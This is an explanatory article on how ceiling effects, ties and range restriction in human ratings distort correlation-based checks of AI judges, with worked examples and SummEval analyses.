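# Ceiling effects and ties in human ratings: how they distort checks of AI judges

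## How AI judges are checked against human ratings

An AI judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of other AI systems in place of a person. It is one kind of automatic metric, the general term for a program that scores generated text. A developer can check whether a new summarisation model beats the old one by having a judge assess a few thousand summaries instead of hiring readers. Developers trust a judge when its scores agree with human ratings, but that agreement depends on the ratings as well as on the judge. If raters give nearly every output top marks, or put the same label on nearly every item, few comparisons can distinguish a good judge from a bad one, and the agreement figure can be misleadingly high for a useless judge or misleadingly low for a good one.

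Human rating remains the standard, but it is expensive, slow and hard to scale. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) gives this as the reason for using language models as evaluators instead. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, miss qualities like readability and coherence. An AI judge saves money only if its scores can replace the raters' scores, so its makers collect human labels for a small sample and report how well the judge's scores match them. Four legal experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on drafting appeal court judgments, and the paper offers the AI judge's agreement with them as grounds for using it on a large scale.

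Researchers call this kind of test meta-evaluation. Papers report different measures of how well the judge matches people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists correlations with quality ratings, correlations between rankings of systems, agreement with pairwise preferences and agreement with pooled human labels.

### One check from start to finish

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for N systems and M inputs. Each system produces one output per input. People and the metric each score all N × M outputs, and a correlation coefficient reduces the two lists of scores to one number. N usually ranges from a few to a few dozen, and M from tens to thousands.

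SummEval is a public dataset of 1,600 news summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses these ratings to test AI judges, comparing the judge's scores with each panel's average. The judge's prompt contains the rating criteria, the article, the summary and a request for a single digit. The score is the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a model that puts 70% on 4 and 30% on 5 yields a score of 4.3. If the model wrote out its most likely digit instead, the score would be 4. Exact ties are rare with weighted averages but very common with whole digits.

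Other developers first turn the ratings into comparisons. For *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for evaluating how language models write, annotators used a 1-to-5 scale to rate nine models' responses to each of 200 instructions. The researchers then paired the responses and measured how consistently the judge gave a higher score to the one that people scored higher.

In a made-up example, systems A, B and C each summarise the same four articles, and a human rater and an AI judge both score the twelve summaries from 1 to 5.

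| System | Human ratings, articles 1–4 | Human average | Judge scores, articles 1–4 | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.5 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 |
| C | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.0 |

Pearson's correlation over the twelve summaries is 0.48. A paper might report only that number, but to interpret it, readers also need to know which coefficient the researcher used and whether they averaged anything before computing it.

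### What the three correlations measure

All three common coefficients run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when one plots judge against human. For each item one takes the distance of the human rating from the human average and the distance of the judge's score from the judge's average, and multiplies the two. The sum of these products, divided by a measure of how widely both sets of scores spread, is r:

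r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Items far from the average affect Pearson's correlation most, and one extreme item can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with invented data. Adding a single point at (100, 100) to a small, noisy set of scores raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's coefficient is 0.82.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of raw scores. Items with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. A judge that puts every output in the same order as the human ratings has a Spearman's ρ of 1 even if its scores bunch up at one end of the scale, whereas Pearson's r would be lower because the relationship between the two sets of scores is not linear.

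Kendall's τ is computed from pairs of items. For example, these four summaries from the table form six pairs: W, A's summary of article 1 (human 5, judge 5); X, B's summary of article 2 (human 5, judge 4); Y, B's summary of article 1 (human 4, judge 5); and Z, C's summary of article 2 (human 2, judge 3).

| Pair | Human order | Judge order | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | equal | W higher | tied in the human ratings |
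| W, Y | W higher | equal | tied in the judge's scores |
| W, Z | W higher | W higher | concordant |
| X, Y | X higher | Y higher | discordant |
| X, Z | X higher | X higher | concordant |
| Y, Z | Y higher | Y higher | concordant |

A pair is concordant when the human and the judge put the two items in the same order, and discordant when they put them in opposite orders. If at least one of them gives both items the same score, the pair is tied and counts as neither. If the judge had also scored W and X equally, that pair would be tied in both sets of scores.

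Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a τ of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. With ties, τ depends on how tied pairs are counted. The four summaries have three concordant pairs and one discordant pair, a difference of two. Dividing by all six pairs gives 0.33, while dividing by the four untied pairs gives 0.50. Statisticians have proposed several other versions.

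For the same four summaries, the Pearson correlation is 0.74 and the Spearman correlation is 0.50, so a pass mark set for one coefficient does not apply to another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for instance, requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, which it labels "very strong". A pass mark of 0.80 would generally be harder to reach with Kendall's coefficient, which tends to be closer to zero.

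### Single outputs or whole systems

Researchers can measure agreement between an AI judge and human raters at the level of whole systems or single outputs. For system-level agreement, they average the judge's scores and the human scores for each system, then compare the averages. Item-level agreement compares the scores on individual outputs. Translation researchers call this the segment level, where a segment is usually a sentence or a short passage.

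The made-up judge shows how much system-level and summary-level correlations can differ. Its averages for A, B and C match the human averages exactly, so its system-level correlation is 1.00. Across the twelve individual summaries, the correlation is 0.48. Computing it across the three systems within each article and averaging the four results gives 0.60. Within every system, the correlation across the four articles is 0.00, so the judge's scores correctly place A above C on average but don't indicate which of A's summaries are better.

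The names for these variants are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues use "item level" only for the within-system version, while Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for the version within each source text. In the broad sense, "item-level agreement" covers both versions and the pooled figure.

A developer choosing between two models needs the system-level figure, while one who wants the judge to filter out bad answers or pick the best of several drafts needs the item-level figure. In SummEval, the item-level figure is based on 1,600 data points and the system-level figure on only 16. Ties affect the item-level figure more, because single outputs often receive the same rating, whereas two systems' averages over hundreds of outputs are almost never equal.

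The longest-running meta-evaluations come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has held contests for translation metrics for well over a decade. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, who organised the 2025 contest, scored every entry at both levels in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025). Researchers traditionally used Pearson correlation, but they found that a few outlying systems could change it a lot, and moved towards measuring the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as humans do (*Mind Which Bird You Favour*, 2026).

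### The labels people supply

A rating from 1 to 5 is a direct judgement, in which the rater reads the output and picks a number for overall quality or one aspect. When several people rate the same output, researchers usually average their ratings, which also breaks some ties. Translation evaluations have also used finer scales. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes direct assessment, in which mostly non-expert raters give a score from 0 to 100, and Error Span Annotation, in which experts first mark the errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. In the 2025 contest, the guidance for Error Span Annotation described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

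Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives the error a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. WMT (2026) defines a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning, and a minor error as an imperfection, such as awkward phrasing, that leaves the core message intact. The overall score is calculated from the marked errors rather than chosen by the rater. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave most major errors a weight of 5 and most minor ones a weight of 1, with 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. They also told raters to mark at most five errors per passage.

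Scores under this scheme run from 0, meaning no errors, to 25. A translation with one mistranslated name and two clumsy phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Some researchers count errors as negative points, which makes higher scores better, so anyone correlating a judge with MQM scores has to check the sign first. Whole-number weights also produce accidental ties, since one major error and five minor ones both score 5.

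Safety work often needs only two labels, with raters marking each request or model reply as safe or unsafe. The share of items with a given label is that label's prevalence, and any two items with the same label form a tied pair. If 5 replies in 100 are unsafe, only 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs, just under a tenth, are not tied. Researchers therefore tend to report the percentage of matching labels, or a chance-corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected if both raters had labelled independently at their own rates. WMT (2026) introduced a two-value label for translation as well, in a task where a program must determine whether a passage is error-free and so fit to publish with no further human work.

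To give a pairwise preference, a rater compares two outputs for the same input and says which is better, often with the option to call a tie. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compares three ways of collecting translation labels: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and ranking two side by side without detailed error marking. A researcher can also derive preferences from separate ratings, as in *RAVEL*, but every tie in those ratings then becomes a tie in the preferences. If two summaries each received a 5, their ratings yield no preference, even though a rater who saw them side by side might well have preferred one.

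### Why outputs share the top rating

A ceiling effect is a loss of information when many items receive the highest rating the scale allows. A kitchen scale that stops at 5 kilograms gives the same reading for a 6-kilogram turkey and a 9-kilogram one. Designers of health questionnaires routinely check for the effect; *Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of Adult Food Preferences Questionnaire (FPQ-Adult)* describes it as limited sensitivity to differences at the upper end of a scale. With MQM, the best score is the lowest number, so the same problem occurs when many items score zero. Human labels are saturated when so many of them share one value that they separate few items. The term also fits a safety dataset in which almost every reply is labeled "safe".

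Top ratings become more common as AI systems improve. Deutsch and colleagues point out that better translation systems produce more "perfect" outputs, and raters give all of these the same score. But outputs that share a top rating may still differ in quality, as when a rater gives 5 out of 5 to two summaries of one article even though one is slightly better.

The summaries may be equally good. If they are, an AI judge should give them the same score, and a higher score for one reflects something irrelevant, perhaps length.

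Alternatively, both summaries meet the description of a 5 and one is better, but the scale has no higher rating to give it. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* describes the same problem in medicine, where the questionnaire can't distinguish between patients with the highest possible score because it lacks items at its upper end. In this case, a judge that prefers the better summary is correct but gets no credit when checked against the human ratings.

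The rater may also not have looked closely and missed a wrong date in one summary. A careful judge would score that summary lower, and a researcher who trusted the human tie would count this against the judge. Some studies include ways to catch this problem. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) gave its crowdworkers a deliberately simple and visible attention check. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators review finished annotations, their own or someone else's, and let them add errors missed on the first pass.

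Psychotherapy researchers have argued over much the same question, because clients often give top marks on five-point scales when they rate their working relationship with a therapist. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* (Meier, 2022) sets out the rival explanations: a response format that is too narrow, a wish to give the desirable answer, a lack of motivation, and real satisfaction. Meier reasons that unmotivated people who give the same answer to every item should, as a group, choose each option about equally often, so a concentration of ratings at the positive end suggests some other cause. That argument does not apply to MQM, because a translator who skims a passage and marks nothing gives it a perfect score.

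How far to trust a tie depends partly on who rated the outputs and how. Deutsch and colleagues argue that MQM ties should count in a meta-evaluation because they come from expert translators who searched for specific errors, and that a metric should get credit for reproducing them. Gao and colleagues doubt that the same is true of ties on coarse scales such as 1 to 5, where two outputs can share a rating and still differ in ways a reader would notice.

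## What happens to correlation when most ratings are at the top

Suppose a rater scores 100 summaries from 1 to 5, giving 90 of them a 5 and the other 10 a 4. An AI judge gives each summary a different score and places every summary rated 4 below every summary rated 5. The judge has made no mistakes that these ratings can reveal. Yet its Spearman correlation with the rater is only 0.52, and its Kendall's tau-b, the version of Kendall's coefficient that most statistical software computes, is 0.43.

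The 100 summaries form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Both summaries have a 5 in 4,005 of these pairs and both have a 4 in another 45, so the human ratings tie 4,050 pairs. Only 10 × 90 = 900 pairs carry information about which summary the rater thought better. The judge orders all 900 correctly. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026), in *smartcor*, a guide to choosing correlation measures, give the formula for tau-b, where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs and each T counts the pairs tied in only one set of scores:

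τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_human)(C + D + T_judge))

Here C is 900, D is 0, T_human is 4,050 and T_judge is 0, so τ_b = 900 / √(4,950 × 900) = 0.43.

For Spearman's coefficient, the ten summaries rated 4 share ranks 1 to 10, so each gets 5.5, and the ninety rated 5 share ranks 11 to 100, so each gets 55.5. The average rank is 50.5, so each summary rated 4 is 45 below the average and each summary rated 5 is 5 above it. The squares of these differences add up to 10 × 45² + 90 × 5² = 22,500. The judge's ranks run from 1 to 100 without ties, and the squares of their differences from the average add up to 83,325. Multiplying each summary's human difference by its judge difference and adding up the products also gives 22,500, because the judge's ranks average 5.5 and 55.5 in the same two groups.

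ρ = 22,500 / √(22,500 × 83,325) = 0.52

Pearson's correlation is also 0.52 if the judge's scores are evenly spaced. The correlation falls below 1 only because the judge gives ninety different ranks to the ninety summaries that share one human rank. Those differences count as disagreement even if the judge is right about which of the ninety are better.

Other versions of Kendall's coefficient give different figures for the same judge. Plain tau, which divides by all 4,950 pairs, is 0.18. That is the highest value any judge can get with these ratings, according to a formula in *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) that depends only on how many items have each label. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which divides by the untied pairs alone, is 1.00. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) explains that ties restrict tau-b and the tie-corrected Spearman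 coefficient less than plain tau, and do not restrict gamma. But gamma leaves out how the judge handles the 4,050 tied pairs, for which tie-aware accuracy measures can give credit.

A judge that gives every output a distinct score and makes no ordering errors has a lower correlation with human ratings when those ratings are more lopsided. If people use only two ratings and p is the share of outputs with the lower one, the judge's Spearman coefficient is about √(3p(1 − p)) and its tau-b is about √(2p(1 − p)).

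| Human ratings of 100 outputs | Informative pairs | Spearman | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rated 5, 50 rated 4 | 2,500 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 80 rated 5, 20 rated 4 | 1,600 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 90 rated 5, 10 rated 4 | 900 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 95 rated 5, 5 rated 4 | 475 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 98 rated 5, 2 rated 4 | 196 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A judge that wrote 4 or 5 and matched the rater every time would score 1.00 on all of these coefficients in every row. Switching a judge from whole-number ratings to probability-weighted averages can therefore lower its correlation with saturated labels.

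In the 90/10 example, a judge that gives every summary a 5 matches 90% of the ratings, but its correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero. If the judge changes its score to 4 for one of the ten summaries that the rater also gave a 4, the correlation becomes 0.30 and the match rate rises to 91%. If it changes the score for one of the other ninety instead, the correlation is −0.03 and the match rate falls to 89%.

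### When the outputs really are alike

Ratings sometimes bunch together because the outputs differ very little. The correlation then falls because of range restriction, even though the judge hasn't changed. We can calculate the drop by assuming that the judge's score is a linear function of the human rating, plus error of the same typical size at every level of quality. If both sets of scores are scaled to have a variance of 1 in the full population, and their correlation there is r, the human ratings account for r² of the judge's variance and error accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

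Now keep only outputs of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its full value. The part of the judge's variance that follows the ratings falls to r²u², while the error stays at 1 − r². The correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a judge's correlation is r = 0.8 and the outputs have half the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.4 / √0.52, or about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it falls to about 0.32.

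The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates the effect with people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the two scores is 0.66 in the whole group. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the standard deviation of SAT scores is 51% of the whole group's, and the correlation is 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41 for this group.

Correlation also drops when summaries are limited to a narrow range of lower scores, so high quality is not the cause. Maxime Peyrard had found that automatic metrics disagree about which high-scoring summaries are best. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated his analysis in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, splitting the summaries into the low, middle and top thirds of the scoring range. On news summaries from two evaluation contests, the Kendall correlation between two metrics,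 BERTScore and ROUGE-2, was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.24 in the low third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 in the top. These figures compare metrics with one another rather than with people, but *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a similar pattern for correlations with human annotations, which were low or negative for pairs of systems with close scores and nearly perfect for pairs with scores far apart.

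*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) shows a similar difference between two qualities of the same programs. One person and an AI judge rated 20 pairs of programs, each with a decompiler's raw output and a version cleaned up by a language model. For clarity of names, the person's average ratings of the two versions were 2.55 points apart, and the Spearman correlation with the judge was 0.84. For clarity of structure, they were only 0.60 points apart, and the correlation was 0.37. Range restriction probably explains much of the lower correlation but not all, since the judge's ratings also differed more from the person's on structure (0.88 points on average) than on names (0.65).

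Researchers can also widen the range, deliberately or by accident, which makes u greater than 1. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 responses drawn evenly from those that AI judges had scored low, middling and high. Across the 25 models, average human and judge ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.78 when both covered those 300 responses, and at 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. According to the paper, the wider range inflates the 0.78. Some of the difference must also come from having people and judges score the same responses.

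The formula also works in reverse. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection {psych}* gives the version for estimating the full-range correlation R from the restricted one, r, known as Thorndike's Case 2:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

With an observed correlation of 0.55 and u = 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.8. The correction needs a reliable estimate of the full standard deviation, which might come from ratings of a broader mix of systems. It also assumes a straight-line relationship and even scatter, though *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that corrected correlations tend to be less biased than uncorrected ones even when those assumptions don't fully hold. However, the corrected figure describes how the judge would do on a broad mix of outputs. For a developer choosing between two strong models, 0.55 is more relevant because the judge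 will be comparing outputs that are nearly alike.

A low correlation in a narrow range doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes a sensor whose oxygen readings correlated poorly with those of a reference instrument. The volunteers were healthy young adults, and after exercise their true readings ranged only from 96% to 99%. The paper attributes the low correlation to this narrow range and concludes that the device was not at fault. The narrow range is a sound explanation, but a bad sensor would also have produced a low correlation, so other evidence is needed to show that the device is accurate.

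The statisticians Bland and Altman, quoted in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, describe a correlation as a property of the population as well as of the variables. For AI judges, the choice of raters matters too. Narayanan found that one judge's scores for the SummEval summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A narrower range also makes the ratings less reliable, because rater error makes up more of the remaining variance.

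### When the scale hides the differences

Ratings are censored, in statistical terms, when they bunch at the top because the scale has no higher value. The true score is somewhere above the limit, but the recorded score is the limit itself. Wang and Li (2025) define ceiling effects this way in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, and distinguish them from pile-ups of true values, such as the zeros recorded for people who drink no alcohol. By the same reasoning, an MQM score of zero is a true value if the translation has no errors, but ratings are censored when a good summary and an excellent one both get 5 out of 5.

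Suppose the ninety summaries rated 5 differ in quality, and two judges score all 100 summaries. Judge P puts them in exactly the right order. Judge Q puts the ten 4s at the bottom but orders the summaries at random within each group. P's Spearman correlation with the true quality order would be 1.00, and Q's would be about 0.27. Against the human ratings, both correlations are 0.52. Each judge gives its ten lowest scores to the 4s and its ninety highest to the 5s, so both produce the same list of ratings paired with scores, and no statistic calculated from that list can differ between them.

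The range-restriction formula doesn't help here. If an earlier, more varied batch of summaries had ratings with twice the standard deviation, u would be 0.5 and the formula would raise the correlation from 0.52 to 0.77 for both judges, although one ordered the summaries perfectly and the other shuffled ninety of them. The formula assumes that the more extreme outputs are missing from the sample and that the remaining ratings are accurate. With censoring, all the outputs are present, but the ratings no longer show the differences among the top ones. The u calculated from those ratings is therefore wrong, because it treats the ninety 5s as equal. The scatter is also uneven, because a judge that correctly separates the summaries rated 5 appears to make large errors on them.

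One method for censored data is the Tobit model, which economists developed for measurements cut off at a limit. On a 5-point scale, it treats a top rating as "at least 5" instead of exactly 5. Using a normal curve, it takes the probability density of each rating below the limit and, for each rating at the limit, the probability of any score at or above it. Its estimates can differ greatly from those of an ordinary model. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were 7 out of 7. The estimated effect of a child's mood before class on mood afterwards was 0.28 in an ordinary multilevel model and 0.63 in a Tobit model. The two models also handled repeated ratings by the same child differently, so the ceiling may not account for the whole increase.

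A related method, polychoric correlation, treats each rating as a hidden continuous score sorted into categories and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. Harshvardhan and Ranjan simulated data with a true correlation of 0.6 and then reduced the scores to five categories. Pearson's coefficient was about 0.05 too low, while the polychoric estimate was almost exactly right. The polychoric estimate tends to be too high when the hidden scores are skewed or have many extreme values.

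These methods rely on assumptions to fill in the missing detail, and they would still give judges P and Q the same result. Researchers can also disagree about which assumption to make. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, recount a dispute over a failed attempt to repeat an experiment on moral judgement. The original researcher blamed a ceiling effect, and others reanalysed the data with rank tests, with the extreme values removed and with a Tobit model. Those analyses did not find the original effect, but the researchers never agreed on how to measure the ceiling's influence. In the paper's simulations, bias and uncertainty generally grew with the size of the ceiling effect, and the success of a correction depended on how well it matched the type of ceiling.

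### How ten outputs decide the result

With 90 top ratings, every informative pair includes one of the ten summaries rated 4, so changing a few ratings can change the coefficient a lot. In the table, the judge starts with no ordering errors, and its scores stay fixed while the rater changes two or three ratings.

| Change to the human ratings | Summaries rated 4 | Spearman | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
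| None | 10 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| The judge's top two summaries go from 5 to 4 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The judge's top three summaries go from 5 to 4 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| The three 5s that the judge scored lowest go to 4 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| The three 4s that the judge scored lowest go to 5 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Changing three labels in a hundred can move Spearman's coefficient anywhere from 0.31 to 0.58. The third row is close to a worst case, but it could easily happen if the judge gave its top scores to three fluent summaries and the rater later noticed a wrong date in each. With 50 summaries rated 5 and 50 rated 4, changing the labels of the judge's top three in the same way would lower the coefficient from 0.87 to 0.77, a loss of about a tenth, compared with two-fifths in the third row.

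The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't reflect this fragility. For a correlation of 0.31 on 100 items, it gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48. Pohle and colleagues derive intervals that remain valid with many ties, and applying their large-sample approach to the third row gives roughly 0.04 to 0.59. The interval is this wide because the result depends mainly on 13 summaries, ten that the judge placed below all the 5s and three that it placed above them. Thirteen is a small number for a large-sample method, so even this interval is approximate.

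When nearly all ratings are at the top, correlation can barely distinguish a perfect judge from a useless one. If a judge's scores are unrelated to the ratings, its tie-corrected Spearman coefficient varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, however many ties there are. With 100 outputs, such a judge will usually land between −0.20 and 0.20. The best possible judge with distinct scores gets 0.87 when the ratings are evenly split between the top and one lower value, 0.52 when ten are below the top and 0.24 when only two are.

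Spearman correlation varies from sample to sample even for a judge that never makes an ordering error. If 10% of a large pool of summaries deserve a 4, random samples of 100 will usually contain between 5 and 16 of them. The judge's correlation would then range from 0.38 to 0.64 depending only on how many were drawn. Two teams that test the same judge on separate samples could easily report different results and conclude that one of them had the better prompt.

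System-level correlations have the same weakness when the systems are few and similar in quality. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked at German–English translation systems from the 2019 WMT contest, four at a time. For the systems that people ranked second to fifth, two metrics, BLEU and chrF, had a correlation of 1 with the human scores. For the top four, which differ from that group by only one system, the correlation was −1.

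### When a few failures raise the correlation

Saturation can also make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose another judge gives whole-digit scores to the original 100 summaries but cannot tell which are better. It gives a 5 to half of the ninety summaries the rater scored 5 and to half of the ten the rater scored 4, and it gives a 4 to the rest. Its correlation with the ratings is exactly zero. If we add three summaries in the wrong language, which both the rater and the judge score 1, Pearson's correlation over all 103 summaries rises to 0.70.

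The three failures have so much influence because the other ratings hardly vary. The failures account for more than four-fifths of the squared spread in the human ratings, so the Pearson correlation mostly reflects whether a judge gets them right. Rank-based coefficients limit the distance between a failure and everything else, and they are far lower here (0.17 for Spearman and 0.16 for tau-b). The Pearson correlation of 0.70 does show that this judge can catch summaries in the wrong language, which could be useful in a filter, but that ability wouldn't help in choosing between two models that both write in the right language.

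Mathur and colleagues found a real case among 22 English–German translation systems. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source text instead of a reference translation, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Without two outlier systems, the correlation was −0.01. The better metrics' correlations fell much less. YiSi-1's, for example, fell from 0.99 to 0.92. An extreme system can also lower a correlation. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one bad system a very high score, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 when that system was included and 0.13 when it was left out.

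Mathur and colleagues identify outlying systems by how far their human scores lie from the median, relative to the typical distance from it. The method suits system averages but fails on saturated ratings of single outputs. If more than half the ratings are 5, the median is 5 and the typical distance from it is zero, so the calculation divides by zero. Someone checking a judge on single outputs would have to define gross failures in advance, for example as empty or wrong-language answers, and compute the correlation with and without them. Both figures are worth reporting, because leaving the failures out would hide the mistakes of a judge that scored them highly.

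## Inspecting human ratings for saturation before using them

Many of these problems show up in the human ratings alone, so a researcher can find them before running a judge. The inspection takes five calculations: the share of outputs with the top rating, the share of tied pairs, the share of source texts on which every system ties, the score of a judge that gives every output the same rating, and the share of the variation in ratings that depends on which system wrote the output. These calculations require each rater's individual scores and a record of the system and source text for every output.

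SummEval (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is a useful dataset to practise on because its ratings are saturated for some qualities and not for others. Raters scored summaries for coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). Researchers who use the dataset use only the experts' ratings, according to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). The dataset is still used to test AI judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, tests groups of them on 700 of its summaries.

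### Top ratings and tied pairs

The share of top ratings depends on how researchers combine the raters' scores. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that the experts' majority score for consistency is 5 for 89% of the summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) counts a summary as inconsistent if any expert scored it below 5, which is true of 18.4% of the 1,600, so all three experts gave a 5 to the other 81.6%. *REFER* (Narsupalli, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts more than 1,300 summaries with a score of 5 for consistency and more than 1,100 for fluency. Most studies compare the judge with the experts' average, which is 5 only if all three gave a 5, so 81.6% is usually the right figure for consistency.

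The share of tied pairs is roughly the sum of the squares of each rating's share, because the probability that two randomly drawn summaries both have a given rating is that rating's share squared. The majority score for consistency is 5 for 89% of summaries, 3 for 2%, 2 for 7% and 1 for 2%.

0.89² + 0.02² + 0.07² + 0.02² = 0.80

About 80% of pairs are therefore tied, compared with 20% if the five ratings were equally common. Averaging breaks some ties, but 81.6% of summaries have a perfect average, and pairs of these summaries make up 0.816², or 67%, of all pairs. Ties among the remaining summaries can add at most 0.184², or 3%. By the same reasoning, between about 47% and 57% of pairs are tied on fluency.

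Neither figure shows whether the tied summaries are equally good. Atasoy and colleagues had two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for unsupported statements in SummEval. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 242 summaries, and two of the researchers re-examined the first 100 of these. In 61 cases, a model had flagged a summary that all three experts gave a 5, and the researchers upheld 56 of those flags. If the other disputed summaries are similar, about 135 of the 1,306 summaries with perfect scores, or one in ten, contain an error. That estimate may be too high, because the two researchers could see the models' reasons before deciding.

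### Articles on which every system ties

Many studies measure a judge's correlation with human ratings across systems for each source text, then average the results. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) call this the summary-level protocol in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*. If every system has the same human rating on a text, the correlation for that text is undefined. Researchers can leave such texts out or count them as zero, and the choice matters a lot when there are many. A judge that averages 0.60 on 30 texts and has no defined correlation on 70 others scores 0.60 if the 70 are left out and 0.18 if they count as zero.

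This problem is minor when all 16 SummEval systems are included. If imperfect consistency scores were scattered at random, all 16 systems would tie on about 4 of the 100 articles (0.816¹⁶ = 0.04). The actual number may be lower because a few weak systems make many of the errors.

Saturation becomes a serious problem when a researcher compares only systems that are good at the same thing. LEAD-3, NEUSUM and BanditSum all build summaries by copying sentences from the article, so they rarely misstate facts. Their average consistency ratings are 4.98, 4.98 and 4.99 out of 5. Each average comes from 300 ratings, three for each article, so an average of 4.98 means the system lost about six points in total, or at most seven after allowing for rounding. BanditSum lost at most four. The three systems therefore have at most 18 imperfect summaries between them and tie on at least 82 of the 100 articles,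 which makes their consistency ratings almost useless for judging which system did better on a given article.

### What a constant judge would score

A judge that gives every summary a 5 for consistency matches the experts' majority score 89% of the time. Reports of a real judge's accuracy should include this baseline. Atasoy and colleagues provide a good comparison because they ran the same two models on SummEval and on QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries, about half of which contain an error.

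| Dataset | Constant judge | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 81.6% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| QAGS-C | 51.9% | 86.0% | 87.7% |

The models are about equally accurate on both datasets, but they beat the constant judge by more than 34 percentage points on QAGS-C and by only 5 to 7 on SummEval.

The baseline is just as important for newer measures of agreement. Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether a model could replace a human rater. They leave out one expert at a time and count how often the model's score is at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the omitted expert's is. Of the six models they tried on SummEval, Mistral-v3 had the lowest Pearson correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest rate on this test (0.62). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but a rate of only 0.48.

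The reversal comes from the consistency ratings, where Mistral's closeness was 0.87 and the other models' was about 0.45. Mistral gave a 5 about as often as the experts did, while the others gave one only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass their test. As a remedy, they weight each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority score is, so that every score that occurs has the same total weight. The same weighting applied to ordinary accuracy would cut the always-5 judge's result from 0.89 to 0.25 or less, because that judge is right about only one of the four or five scores that occur.

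### How much the ratings depend on the system

Ratings can be well spread out and still be useless for comparing systems. Eta squared, written η², measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the systems' averages:

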